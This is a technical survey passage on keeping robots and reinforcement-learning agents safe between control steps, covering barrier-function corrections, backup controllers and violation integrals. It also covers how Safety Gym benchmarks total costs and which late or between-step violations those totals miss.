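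The proof requires the rule to hold at every moment, but a program that keeps each action constant between control steps checks the rule only at those steps. If α = 3 and the robot is 0.6 metres from the zone, the rule allows it to approach at 1.8 m/s. If it keeps that speed for 0.5 seconds, it ends up 0.3 metres inside the zone. A control interval shorter than 1/α would prevent this particular violation.

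When a robot moves along a curved boundary, no interval between readings is short enough to prevent every violation. Suppose the robot must stay inside a circle with a radius of five metres and is driving along its edge at 2 m/s. At the reading, its distance from the edge isn't changing, so the rule allows the movement. The robot then drives straight for 0.1 seconds and ends up 4 millimetres outside the circle. More frequent readings make the violation smaller but don't eliminate it, as in the cruise-control simulation that started exactly at its safety limit.

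### How much stricter the rule must be

A designer can compensate for the hold by adding a correction ν to the rule, so that the filter requires ġ ≥ −αg + ν at each reading. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several ways to calculate ν. They also calculate how far from the boundary the corrected rule stops the approach, a distance they call the physical margin.

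One way is to bound how far the state can move during the interval and how much the rule could change over that distance. The physical margin then shrinks in proportion to Δ, like the simple margin LΔ. Breeden and colleagues obtain a much smaller one by bounding how quickly ġ can change. If ġ can change by at most A per second, they require, in the version that lets the robot approach fastest,

$$\dot g_k \;\ge\; -\frac{g_k}{\Delta}+\frac{A\Delta}{2},$$

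where g_k and ġ_k are the values at the reading. At a time τ later, the margin is at least

$$g_k+\tau\,\dot g_k-\tfrac12 A\tau^2\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\Delta}\Big)g_k+\tfrac12 A\,\tau(\Delta-\tau)\;\ge\;0 .$$

Both terms in the middle are at least zero for every τ up to Δ, so the whole interval is safe. The rule stops the approach when the margin falls to AΔ²/2. For A = 5 m/s², that margin is 0.625 metres with readings every 0.5 seconds and 0.025 metres, or 25 times smaller, with readings every 0.1 seconds.

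The table gives the lowest physical margin that each correction could achieve for a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a round obstacle with a radius of 10 units.

| How the correction limits the error | Interval 0.1 | Interval 0.01 | Interval 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exponential bound on movement | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Top speed times the interval | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
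| Largest change in the rule over reachable states | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Bound on the change in ġ | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

All four corrections guarantee safety, but a large one can make the task impossible. Breeden and colleagues tested seven variants with an interval of 0.1. Some recalculated the correction at each step using only the states reachable from the current one. Three variants turned the vehicle away from its target. When a second obstacle left a corridor only 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through only with the two variants that bound the change in ġ. In another task, a spacecraft had to turn an instrument toward a target without pointing it near the sun, and three variants eventually steered it away from the target.

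### Testing a backup controller that holds its actions

A rule about distance alone is not enough if the robot can't stop quickly. At 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s², the robot needs 0.4 metres to stop, so if it is 0.3 metres from an obstacle, braking can't prevent a collision. The barrier function must exclude all such states, which are hard to calculate for complicated machines.

Singletary and colleagues avoid calculating it by simulating a backup controller's return to a small safe region, as in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. The simulated controller updates its action once every Δ seconds, as the real one would, and the simulated path must satisfy the constraint between updates too.

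The filter then looks for an action that keeps such a return possible. It tests the barrier rule for every state the robot could reach under any action before the next update, so the result also covers the time between readings. If no action passes this test, the robot uses the backup action, which the simulation has already shown to be safe.

The guarantee requires an accurate model. The practical version also assumes that two nearby starting states don't drift apart under the same actions, so that the program can simulate one path instead of a whole set. A Segway, which balances on two wheels, doesn't have this property, so Singletary and colleagues added a feedback controller that provides it. They also handle a known delay between calculating an action and applying it. The program stores the actions it has calculated but not yet applied, predicts the state in which the new action will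 take effect, and applies the test there.

The method was tested only in simulation, on a Segway with noisy sensors that had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. An ordinary barrier rule kept it there with 40 updates per second, but failed with 20 updates per second or a delay of 30 milliseconds. The stricter rule kept it within the limit. The program applied the stricter rule at only the ten points of the backup path closest to the limit, whereas the proof covers the whole path.

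On the quadrotor task in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states and a hand-designed one from 60%, so the learned one left the main policy more freedom. Adding the filter only after training still kept every episode safe, but the quadrotor then followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately than when the policy had trained with the filter. Adding two walls nearly tripled the number of inequalities the filter had to satisfy, from 110 to 312, but each decision took only 32% longer.

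### Accepting a slightly larger safe set

Instead of making the rule stricter, a designer can keep the original controller and calculate how far it might overstep. Bahati and colleagues show how the error builds up during a hold. If the state moves by at most B per second, it is never more than BΔ from the last reading. If the controller's action changes by at most K for each unit of movement, the held action differs from the correct one by at most KBΔ. If each unit of error in the action changes ġ by at most λ, the total error in ġ is at most λKBΔ. For the simple rule with rate α, the margin can then never fall below −d, where

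$$d=\frac{\lambda K B\,\Delta}{\alpha}.$$

At g = −d, the original rule would make the margin rise at αd, which is just enough to offset the error. The robot therefore stays in a safe set enlarged by d. For a robot with a top speed of 2 m/s whose approach speed is α times its distance from the zone, K is α and λ is 1. With readings every 0.1 seconds, d is then 0.2 metres, the same as the simple margin LΔ. If a violation of this size is unacceptable, the designer can give the controller a forbidden zone that is 0.2 metres larger.

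Bahati and colleagues aim to avoid any violation of the original limit. They shift each action in the direction that increases the margin, and prove that this prevents violations if the readings are frequent enough. The proof requires the action to directly affect ġ everywhere on the boundary. A robot that controls only its acceleration doesn't meet this requirement if g is just its distance from the zone, because ġ then depends on the robot's current velocity, which acceleration takes time to change.

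The required sampling rate depends on constants that Bahati and colleagues acknowledge are hard to find in practice. They therefore also describe an event-triggered version, in which a program monitors the barrier rule continuously and calculates a new action only when the rule is about to fail. The designer no longer needs to calculate the sampling rate, but the robot needs sensors that can monitor the state between updates.

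In the cruise-control simulation, the car had a target speed of 22 m/s but had to keep a safe distance from another car moving at about 14 m/s. With the adjusted controller, the car stayed within the original limit when readings were frequent enough, but still exceeded it at lower sampling rates. With the event-triggered version, the car also stayed within the limit, and the controller needed fewer updates.

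### Predicting the next reading

A filter can also predict the margin at the next reading and require a buffer there. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, propose a condition that, in its simplest form, is

$$g_{k+1}\;\ge\;(1-\rho)\,g_k+\delta,\qquad \delta\ge L\Delta ,$$

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the current margin isn't negative, the next one must be at least δ. The margin can't have been more than LΔ lower at any moment since the last reading, so the whole interval is safe. Without δ, the condition guarantees safety only at the readings. The filter must be able to find a suitable action at every step, and a vehicle that is already too close to stop has none.

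This approach also works when an action affects the margin only indirectly. Acceleration doesn't change a vehicle's distance from the zone immediately, but by the next reading it has changed the vehicle's position by aΔ²/2. The prediction must include this term. If the program only multiplies the current speed by Δ, the condition doesn't depend on acceleration, so the filter can't use acceleration to satisfy it.

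Tan and colleagues suggest three ways to predict the next margin. A program can approximate the system with linear equations, integrate the full equations numerically, or simulate many possible actions in parallel and keep those that pass. With any of these methods, the designer must add the largest possible prediction error to δ.

In the paper's first simulation, a vehicle started at a speed of 2, ten units from a limit, and could accelerate or brake at up to 10. With a new action every 0.1 seconds and a buffer of only 0.01, the filter kept it within the limit. The paper's formula requires a buffer of at least 1 for that range of accelerations, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover this run. The formula aΔ²/8 suggests why such a small buffer could work. If the vehicle holds its acceleration constant between readings and is at least 0.0125 from the limit at both, it can't cross the limit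 in between. A rule that used the bound on acceleration would therefore need a buffer only one eightieth of the paper's minimum.

In another simulation, a wheeled robot had to drive over uneven ground without tipping over. The limit depended directly on the action, because a sharp turn at high speed makes tipping more likely. The original controller repeatedly broke the limit, but the filtered one did not.

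### Adding up violations over the whole interval

A planner doesn't need a margin at each time point if it can calculate how much violation occurs between them. Elango and colleagues do this by adding another number, y, to the robot's state. For a single constraint, it grows at the rate

$$\dot y=\big(\max\{0,-g(x)\}\big)^2 .$$

y grows only while the robot is inside the zone, at a rate proportional to the square of the robot's depth. It never decreases, so later good behavior can't offset an earlier violation. If y is the same at the end of an interval as at the start, the path was safe throughout. Elango and colleagues trace this idea back to the 1960s.

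In practice, they allow y to grow by a small amount ε per interval. Wherever the path is safe, y is constant and small changes to the path don't affect it, so the constraint gives the optimizer no information about which way to move. This breaks a standard condition for the optimizer's convergence proof. A positive ε avoids the problem but permits small violations. Their depth is at most

$$(4\,\varepsilon\,L)^{1/3},$$

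provided that ε isn't too large for the length of the interval. A limit on depth exists because the margin can change only at a limited speed, so a deep violation must last long enough to add a noticeable amount to y.

The cube root makes the choice of ε important. With L = 2 m/s and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 9 centimetres. A robot that crosses the 0.1-metre strip from the earlier example at 2 m/s gets at most 5 centimetres inside it and increases y by only 0.00004, so the planner would accept the crossing. With ε = 0.00001, the bound is 4.3 centimetres and the planner would reject the crossing. Alternatively, the planner can keep the larger ε and enlarge the strip by 9 centimetres on each side, which rules out any violation of the original strip. In their task with moving obstacles, after scaling the variables, Elango and colleagues found that an ε of about 0.0001 kept violations below 1%.

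Checking more time points would also catch more violations, but each point adds a constraint for every obstacle. With 20 obstacles and 15 intervals, ten checks per interval require 3,000 constraints. Integrating the total violation over each interval requires only 15, and the planner can reduce violations by lowering ε without adding time points. The planner must still approximate the integral by evaluating the margin at many moments, so too long a numerical step could miss a very thin obstacle.

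The method is fast enough to use during operation in some cases. Elango and colleagues needed 59 milliseconds on average to plan a path around obstacles and 43 milliseconds to plan a rocket landing. Others have since adopted the idea. *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) gives each of several interacting agents its own running total of violation. *Continuous-Time Estimation-Aware Optimal Control of Mobile Sensors for Target Tracking* (2026) plans paths for moving sensors and requires their accumulated violation to be zero at the end.

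In reinforcement learning, a simulator could record the increase in y over each control step as that step's cost. This would include violations between steps, but a discount factor would still give late ones less weight.

### Learning in continuous time

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) aims to guarantee safety while an agent is still learning how a system moves. The system is subject to random disturbances, and the agent observes it only at separate times. The agent starts with some controls already known to be safe and gradually tries others. From the results, it learns to predict how the system will move, how likely the system is to stay in the safe region, and how likely it is to return to the usual starting conditions, where another trial can begin.

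The method guarantees that trajectories stay in the safe region with high probability during learning. Unlike a barrier rule for a system without random disturbances, it leaves a small probability of violation. It doesn't need a complete model in advance, but it assumes that the system responds smoothly to changes in time, state and control. Without this assumption, a safe trial would be no evidence that a slightly different one is safe.

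*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) also starts from controller settings known to be safe and searches for better ones without knowing the dynamics. It assumes a known limit on how much the safety measure can change when the settings change, so if one setting is safe by a wide enough margin, nearby settings must be safe too. The reasoning is the same as for LΔ, but applied to changes in the settings instead of the passage of time.

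Other continuous-time methods address only part of the problem. *Safety-Constrained Optimal Control and Hamiltonian-Gradient Learning for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) imposes its constraint at every moment of a fixed period and doesn't require the exact dynamics. However, it assumes an approximate model and an agent that can observe the full state at all times, so there are no gaps between readings. *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) allows measurements at separate times, and its results depend on when the agent takes them. Its guarantees concern lost reward and the data needed for learning, not safety.

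Holding a randomly drawn action until the next control step causes a further error. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* compares a policy that does this with an idealized version that acts continuously, and analyzes the error in average behavior separately from the error along individual paths. A limit on expected cost depends on average behavior, but accurate averages are not enough to show that a robot stays out of the zone between readings, because that ban applies to each path.

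### Why readings alone are not enough

Without some limit on how the system moves, no number of separate readings can prove that it stayed safe between them. If a robot has a top speed of L and can reverse instantly, a violation is possible between two readings taken time Δ apart whenever the margin at both is less than LΔ/2. A safety guarantee therefore needs either a bound on the system's speed or a model for calculating where it will go. The event-triggered controller can do without a known bound only because it monitors the state continuously.

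The bound L must include everything that can change the margin. For a fixed zone, L is the robot's top speed of 2 m/s. If the zone surrounds a person who may walk toward the robot at 1.5 m/s, L is 3.5 m/s, and the required margin at ten readings per second rises from 0.2 to 0.35 metres.

Training data can't establish an upper bound on L, because the highest speed observed so far is only a lower bound. If the robot later reaches 2.5 m/s on a ramp, a margin based on 2 m/s is 5 centimetres too small. A mechanical speed limiter is a better basis for the calculation.

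A policy learned without a model can still use a filter that relies on one. Designers who train in simulation already have a model in the simulator, but the real machine will move somewhat differently. If the simulator's prediction of the distance to the zone at the next reading can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, the buffer δ must be 5 centimetres larger.

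## What the standard benchmarks record and leave out

Researchers often judge a constrained agent by its score on a shared set of simulated tasks. If the score leaves out some kinds of harm, an agent that causes that harm can look as safe as one that doesn't.

Much of this testing goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they scored agents on it. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the average total must satisfy

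$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big]\le 25 .$$

The sum has no discount factor. The limit of 25, which allows a violation on 2.5% of steps, was chosen for these experiments. The suite leaves the constraint and its limit to the designer.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, extended the suite and kept the limit of 25. They define the constraint as a discounted sum over an endless run but report undiscounted totals. On the Ant velocity task, for example, an agent trained without a constraint had an average cost of 944, whereas a discounted sum cannot exceed 100 when each step has a cost of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.99. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, also define a discounted constraint and report costs as high as 390. A reader who relies only on the formulas would misread these results. Wagner and colleagues cite Ray and colleagues as an example of the discounted formulation.

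### The multiplier and the critic use different sums

PPO-Lagrangian, a common baseline on these tasks, combines the learning algorithm PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In the version that Ji and colleagues tested, the agent collects 20,000 steps of experience before each update. The update uses cost to adjust the multiplier λ and to change the policy according to each action's cost advantage, which is the extra cost expected from the action compared with the policy's usual behavior. The cost advantage comes from a critic with γ = 0.99.

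Published formulas use different costs for the multiplier. Ray and colleagues derive the multiplier from the undiscounted total, while Liu and colleagues use the critic's discounted forecast. The two rules differ greatly, since a discounted sum of 25 corresponds to a total of 250 if violations are spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

The costs of four baselines from the OmniSafe library are strong evidence that their multipliers respond to the undiscounted total. Liu and colleagues ran these baselines on two navigation tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and all eight average costs were between 21 and 28, close to 25. Ji and colleagues' unconstrained PPO agents had costs of 48 and 59 on these tasks, which would give discounted sums of about 5 and 6 if the violations were spread evenly. A multiplier that compared those sums with 25 would have stayed near zero and had little effect.

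The multiplier therefore reacts to late harm at full weight, but the policy update still discounts it. Tessler and colleagues use the same combination, and it works when harm follows quickly. For delayed harm, the way the program calculates the cost advantage adds a further difficulty. The usual estimate is

$$\hat A_C(t)=\sum_{k\ge 0}(0.95\,\gamma)^k\Big[c_{t+k}+\gamma V_C(s_{t+k+1})-V_C(s_{t+k})\Big].$$

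Each bracket measures how far the critic's forecast was too low or too high at that step. With γ = 0.99, an error 10 steps after the action has a weight of 0.54, and one 100 steps after has a weight of 0.002.

In the warehouse example, the robot skips its recharge at step 50 and blocks the forbidden zone from step 900 to the end. If the critic has learned that a low battery leads to a breakdown, the surprise comes when the robot skips the recharge, but it is only about 0.012, the discounted cost of blocking the zone for the last 100 steps. If the critic hasn't learned this, the surprise comes at the breakdown, and its weight in judging the decision at step 50 is less than 10⁻²². Training then gives the robot practically no evidence against skipping the recharge, whatever the value of λ.

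Even with a perfect critic, λ may not rise far enough during training. It must exceed 66 times the reward for a parcel to make skipping the recharge unattractive. Ji and colleagues adjust λ with Adam, an optimizer whose step size hardly depends on how far the cost exceeds the limit. At their learning rate of 0.035, if λ keeps rising, it gains about 35 in 1,000 updates, the length of Wagner and colleagues' training runs. With a reward of 1 per parcel, λ would need about 1,900 updates, or 38 million steps of experience, to reach 66. This estimate ignores any rescaling of the advantages in the software.

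Long before that, the multiplier λ becomes high enough to deter ordinary shortcuts, whose cost is immediate. The total cost can then fall below the limit while the delayed harm stays the same. Suppose the robot spends 20 steps per episode in the zone because of shortcuts. In one episode in five, it also skips a recharge to make a long delivery and breaks down in the zone for 100 steps. Breakdowns therefore add an average of 20 steps per episode, bringing the total to 40. λ rises until the robot cuts its shortcuts from 20 steps to 5. The average total is now 25, which satisfies the limit, so λ stops rising. The robot still blocks the zone for 100 steps in every fifth episode, and breakdowns now account for four fifths of its cost instead of half.

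### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, in 2017. It has no multiplier that builds up over many updates. Instead, it predicts how each policy change will affect the cost and looks for a change that keeps the cost within the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, give the condition for changing the current policy π_k to a new policy π as

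$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le d .$$

J_C(π_k) is the current policy's cost, and the second term is the predicted change in that cost. Both terms are discounted, so the formula is consistent, but it limits a discounted sum, which gives later harm less weight.

On the benchmarks, CPO apparently limits the total cost rather than the discounted sum. In the Swimmer task, Ji and colleagues' unconstrained agent had a total cost of 171. If that cost were spread evenly, its discounted sum would be about 17, which would already satisfy a discounted limit of 25. CPO still reduced the total to 20.

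If a programmer replaces J_C(π_k) with the undiscounted total but leaves the second term unchanged, the condition mixes two scales. Suppose the limit is 25 and the present total is 20. The condition then allows a predicted increase of 5 in the discounted sum, which means 50 more violations per episode if they are evenly spread. If the total is 40, the condition requires a reduction of 15 in a discounted sum that is only about 4. No policy can achieve this, so CPO only reduces cost, without regard to reward. CPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update, which lessens the effect of both errors. A programmer can avoid them by rescaling one of the terms, but no single rescaling works for harm that comes late in the episode, because the ratio between the total and the discounted sum depends on when the harm occurs.

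CPO did poorly in Ray and colleagues' tests. Averaged over 18 tasks, it exceeded the cost limit by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO did, compared with 3% for PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO. They also tested CPO without the learned failure predictor that adjusted the cost signal in the 2017 experiments. Such a predictor can assign a cost before the harm occurs, which shortens the delay between an action and its cost. The results therefore don't show how CPO would have done with the predictor.

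### What a total can and cannot reveal

The benchmark adds up violations without discounting, which exposes some failures of discounting. The high costs that Moghimi and Ávila Pires found with discounted budget tracking would not be visible otherwise. A robot that waits until step 138 and then stays in the zone would accumulate 862 violations and clearly fail.

The average total doesn't show how cost is distributed over episodes. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's tests on CarGoal1, a version of their agent with a limit of 25 on average cost met the limit with an average of 24.4, but 36% of its episodes exceeded 25, and those averaged 46. Their main version, which penalizes only the cost above the limit, exceeded it in 9% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues' agent had an average cost of 18 on the Point Goal task, but 68% of its episodes had no violations, so the rest averaged about 56.

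The benchmark's single cost also combines different kinds of harm. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, a step has a cost of 1 even if the robot both enters a hazardous area and hits a vase. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of their agent with separate budgets for hazardous areas, touching vases and moving them. In one setting, the three average costs were 6.6, 0.8 and 5.9, which add up to 13.3. The benchmark's total was 12.5, probably because it counts a step with more than one kind of harm only once.

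The total also doesn't show when in an episode the violations occurred. Twenty-five one-step visits to a hazardous area, spread over the episode, have the same total as a breakdown that starts at step 975 and would have continued for hours. Counting stops at step 1,000, when Safety Gym starts a new episode with a new random layout and removes whatever the robot was about to hit.

The scores may also miss violations between control steps. Ray and colleagues describe a cost signal at every time step, but don't state how many simulator steps one control step covers, or whether the program checks for unsafe contact throughout the control step or only at its end.

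Ray and colleagues also recommend reporting the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A rate of 0.025 corresponds to 25 violations per episode. The cost rate includes harm the agent causes while learning, which the final score omits. But they acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often an agent exceeds the limit during training and how quickly it gets back under. These measures describe timing across training, not within an episode.

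The tasks contain little delayed harm, because the cost comes as soon as the robot does something unsafe, and no task has anything like a battery that runs down over hundreds of steps. So an agent can score well without facing a choice like the warehouse robot's about recharging. Safety Gym lets users build their own tasks, so a designer could add such a choice.

### Tests for late and hidden violations

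The simplest addition is to count violations by when they occur. A program that already records the cost of each step can divide the 1,000 steps into ten blocks of 100 and report the average cost of each block. A robot with 25 evenly spread violations would show 2.5 in every block, while the robot that breaks down at step 975 would show 25 in the last block and none before. In their simulated sepsis treatment, Wang and colleagues calculated the safety rate only for the period after hour 20.

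A paper with no room for ten numbers could report the discounted sum next to the total. With γ = 0.99, the total is about 10 times the discounted sum if the violations are spread evenly. A much higher ratio means they came late. The ratio is less informative when violations come both early and late, because the early ones dominate the discounted sum.

A high count in the last block may mean that the robot is wearing out or that it is exploiting the end of the episode. Running the trained agent for longer helps to separate these causes. If the violations still begin around step 975 in a run of 10,000 steps, the cause is probably physical. If they move to the new end, the agent is responding to the time limit. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input needs a different test, since it was never trained on values above 1,000. The evaluator can let the episode end normally, keep the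 simulation running with a simple controller that tries to stop the robot safely, and count the violations that follow.

Long runs also reveal harm that begins after the usual cutoff. Pardo and colleagues ran their Hopper agent for a million steps to see whether it kept hopping, and similar runs could record cost. The cost limit has to grow in proportion to the length of the run, so a limit of 25 violations in 1,000 steps becomes 250 in 10,000. Longer runs need not take more computing time if there are fewer of them. For each task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested five trained agents on 1,000 episodes each, or up to five million steps in total. The same number of steps would allow 500 runs of 10,000 steps, but the agents would face only 500 starting layouts instead of 5,000.

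To find violations between control steps, the evaluator can record the cost at every simulator step without changing the agent's observations or actions. Each reading should be weighted by the time it covers, so if one control step spans ten simulator steps, ten unsafe readings count as one unsafe control step. If the average cost across simulator steps is clearly higher than the average across control steps, the robot's movements are timed so that violations fall between control steps. Elango and colleagues similarly checked planned paths by simulating the motion between time points, and found broken limits there.

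The table applies these tests to the warehouse robot. In the strip crossings, the robot moves at 2 m/s, with a control step every 0.1 seconds and a simulator step every 0.01 seconds.

| Behavior | Ordinary total over 1,000 steps | Additional test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 violations, evenly spread | 25 | Count by blocks of 100 steps | 2.5 in each block |
| Permanent breakdown in the zone at step 975 | 25 | Count by blocks of 100 steps | 25 in the last block |
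| Permanent breakdown in the zone at step 1,050 | 0 | Run of 10,000 steps | 8,950 |
| Ten crossings of a 0.1-metre strip, timed between readings | 0 | Cost at every simulator step | 50 unsafe readings, equal to 5 control steps |

Retesting a trained agent at another control rate shows how much its safety depends on quick corrections. Singletary and colleagues did this with a simulated Segway, and Bahati and colleagues with simulated cruise control. The result is harder to interpret for a learned policy. When each action is held for twice as long, the cost may rise because there is more time for a violation between readings, or because the robot moves in ways it did not encounter in training. Recording the cost at every simulator step in both runs shows whether the extra violations happen between readings. A designer who instead retrains the agent at the new rate must also adjust the discount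 factor, episode length and cost budget.
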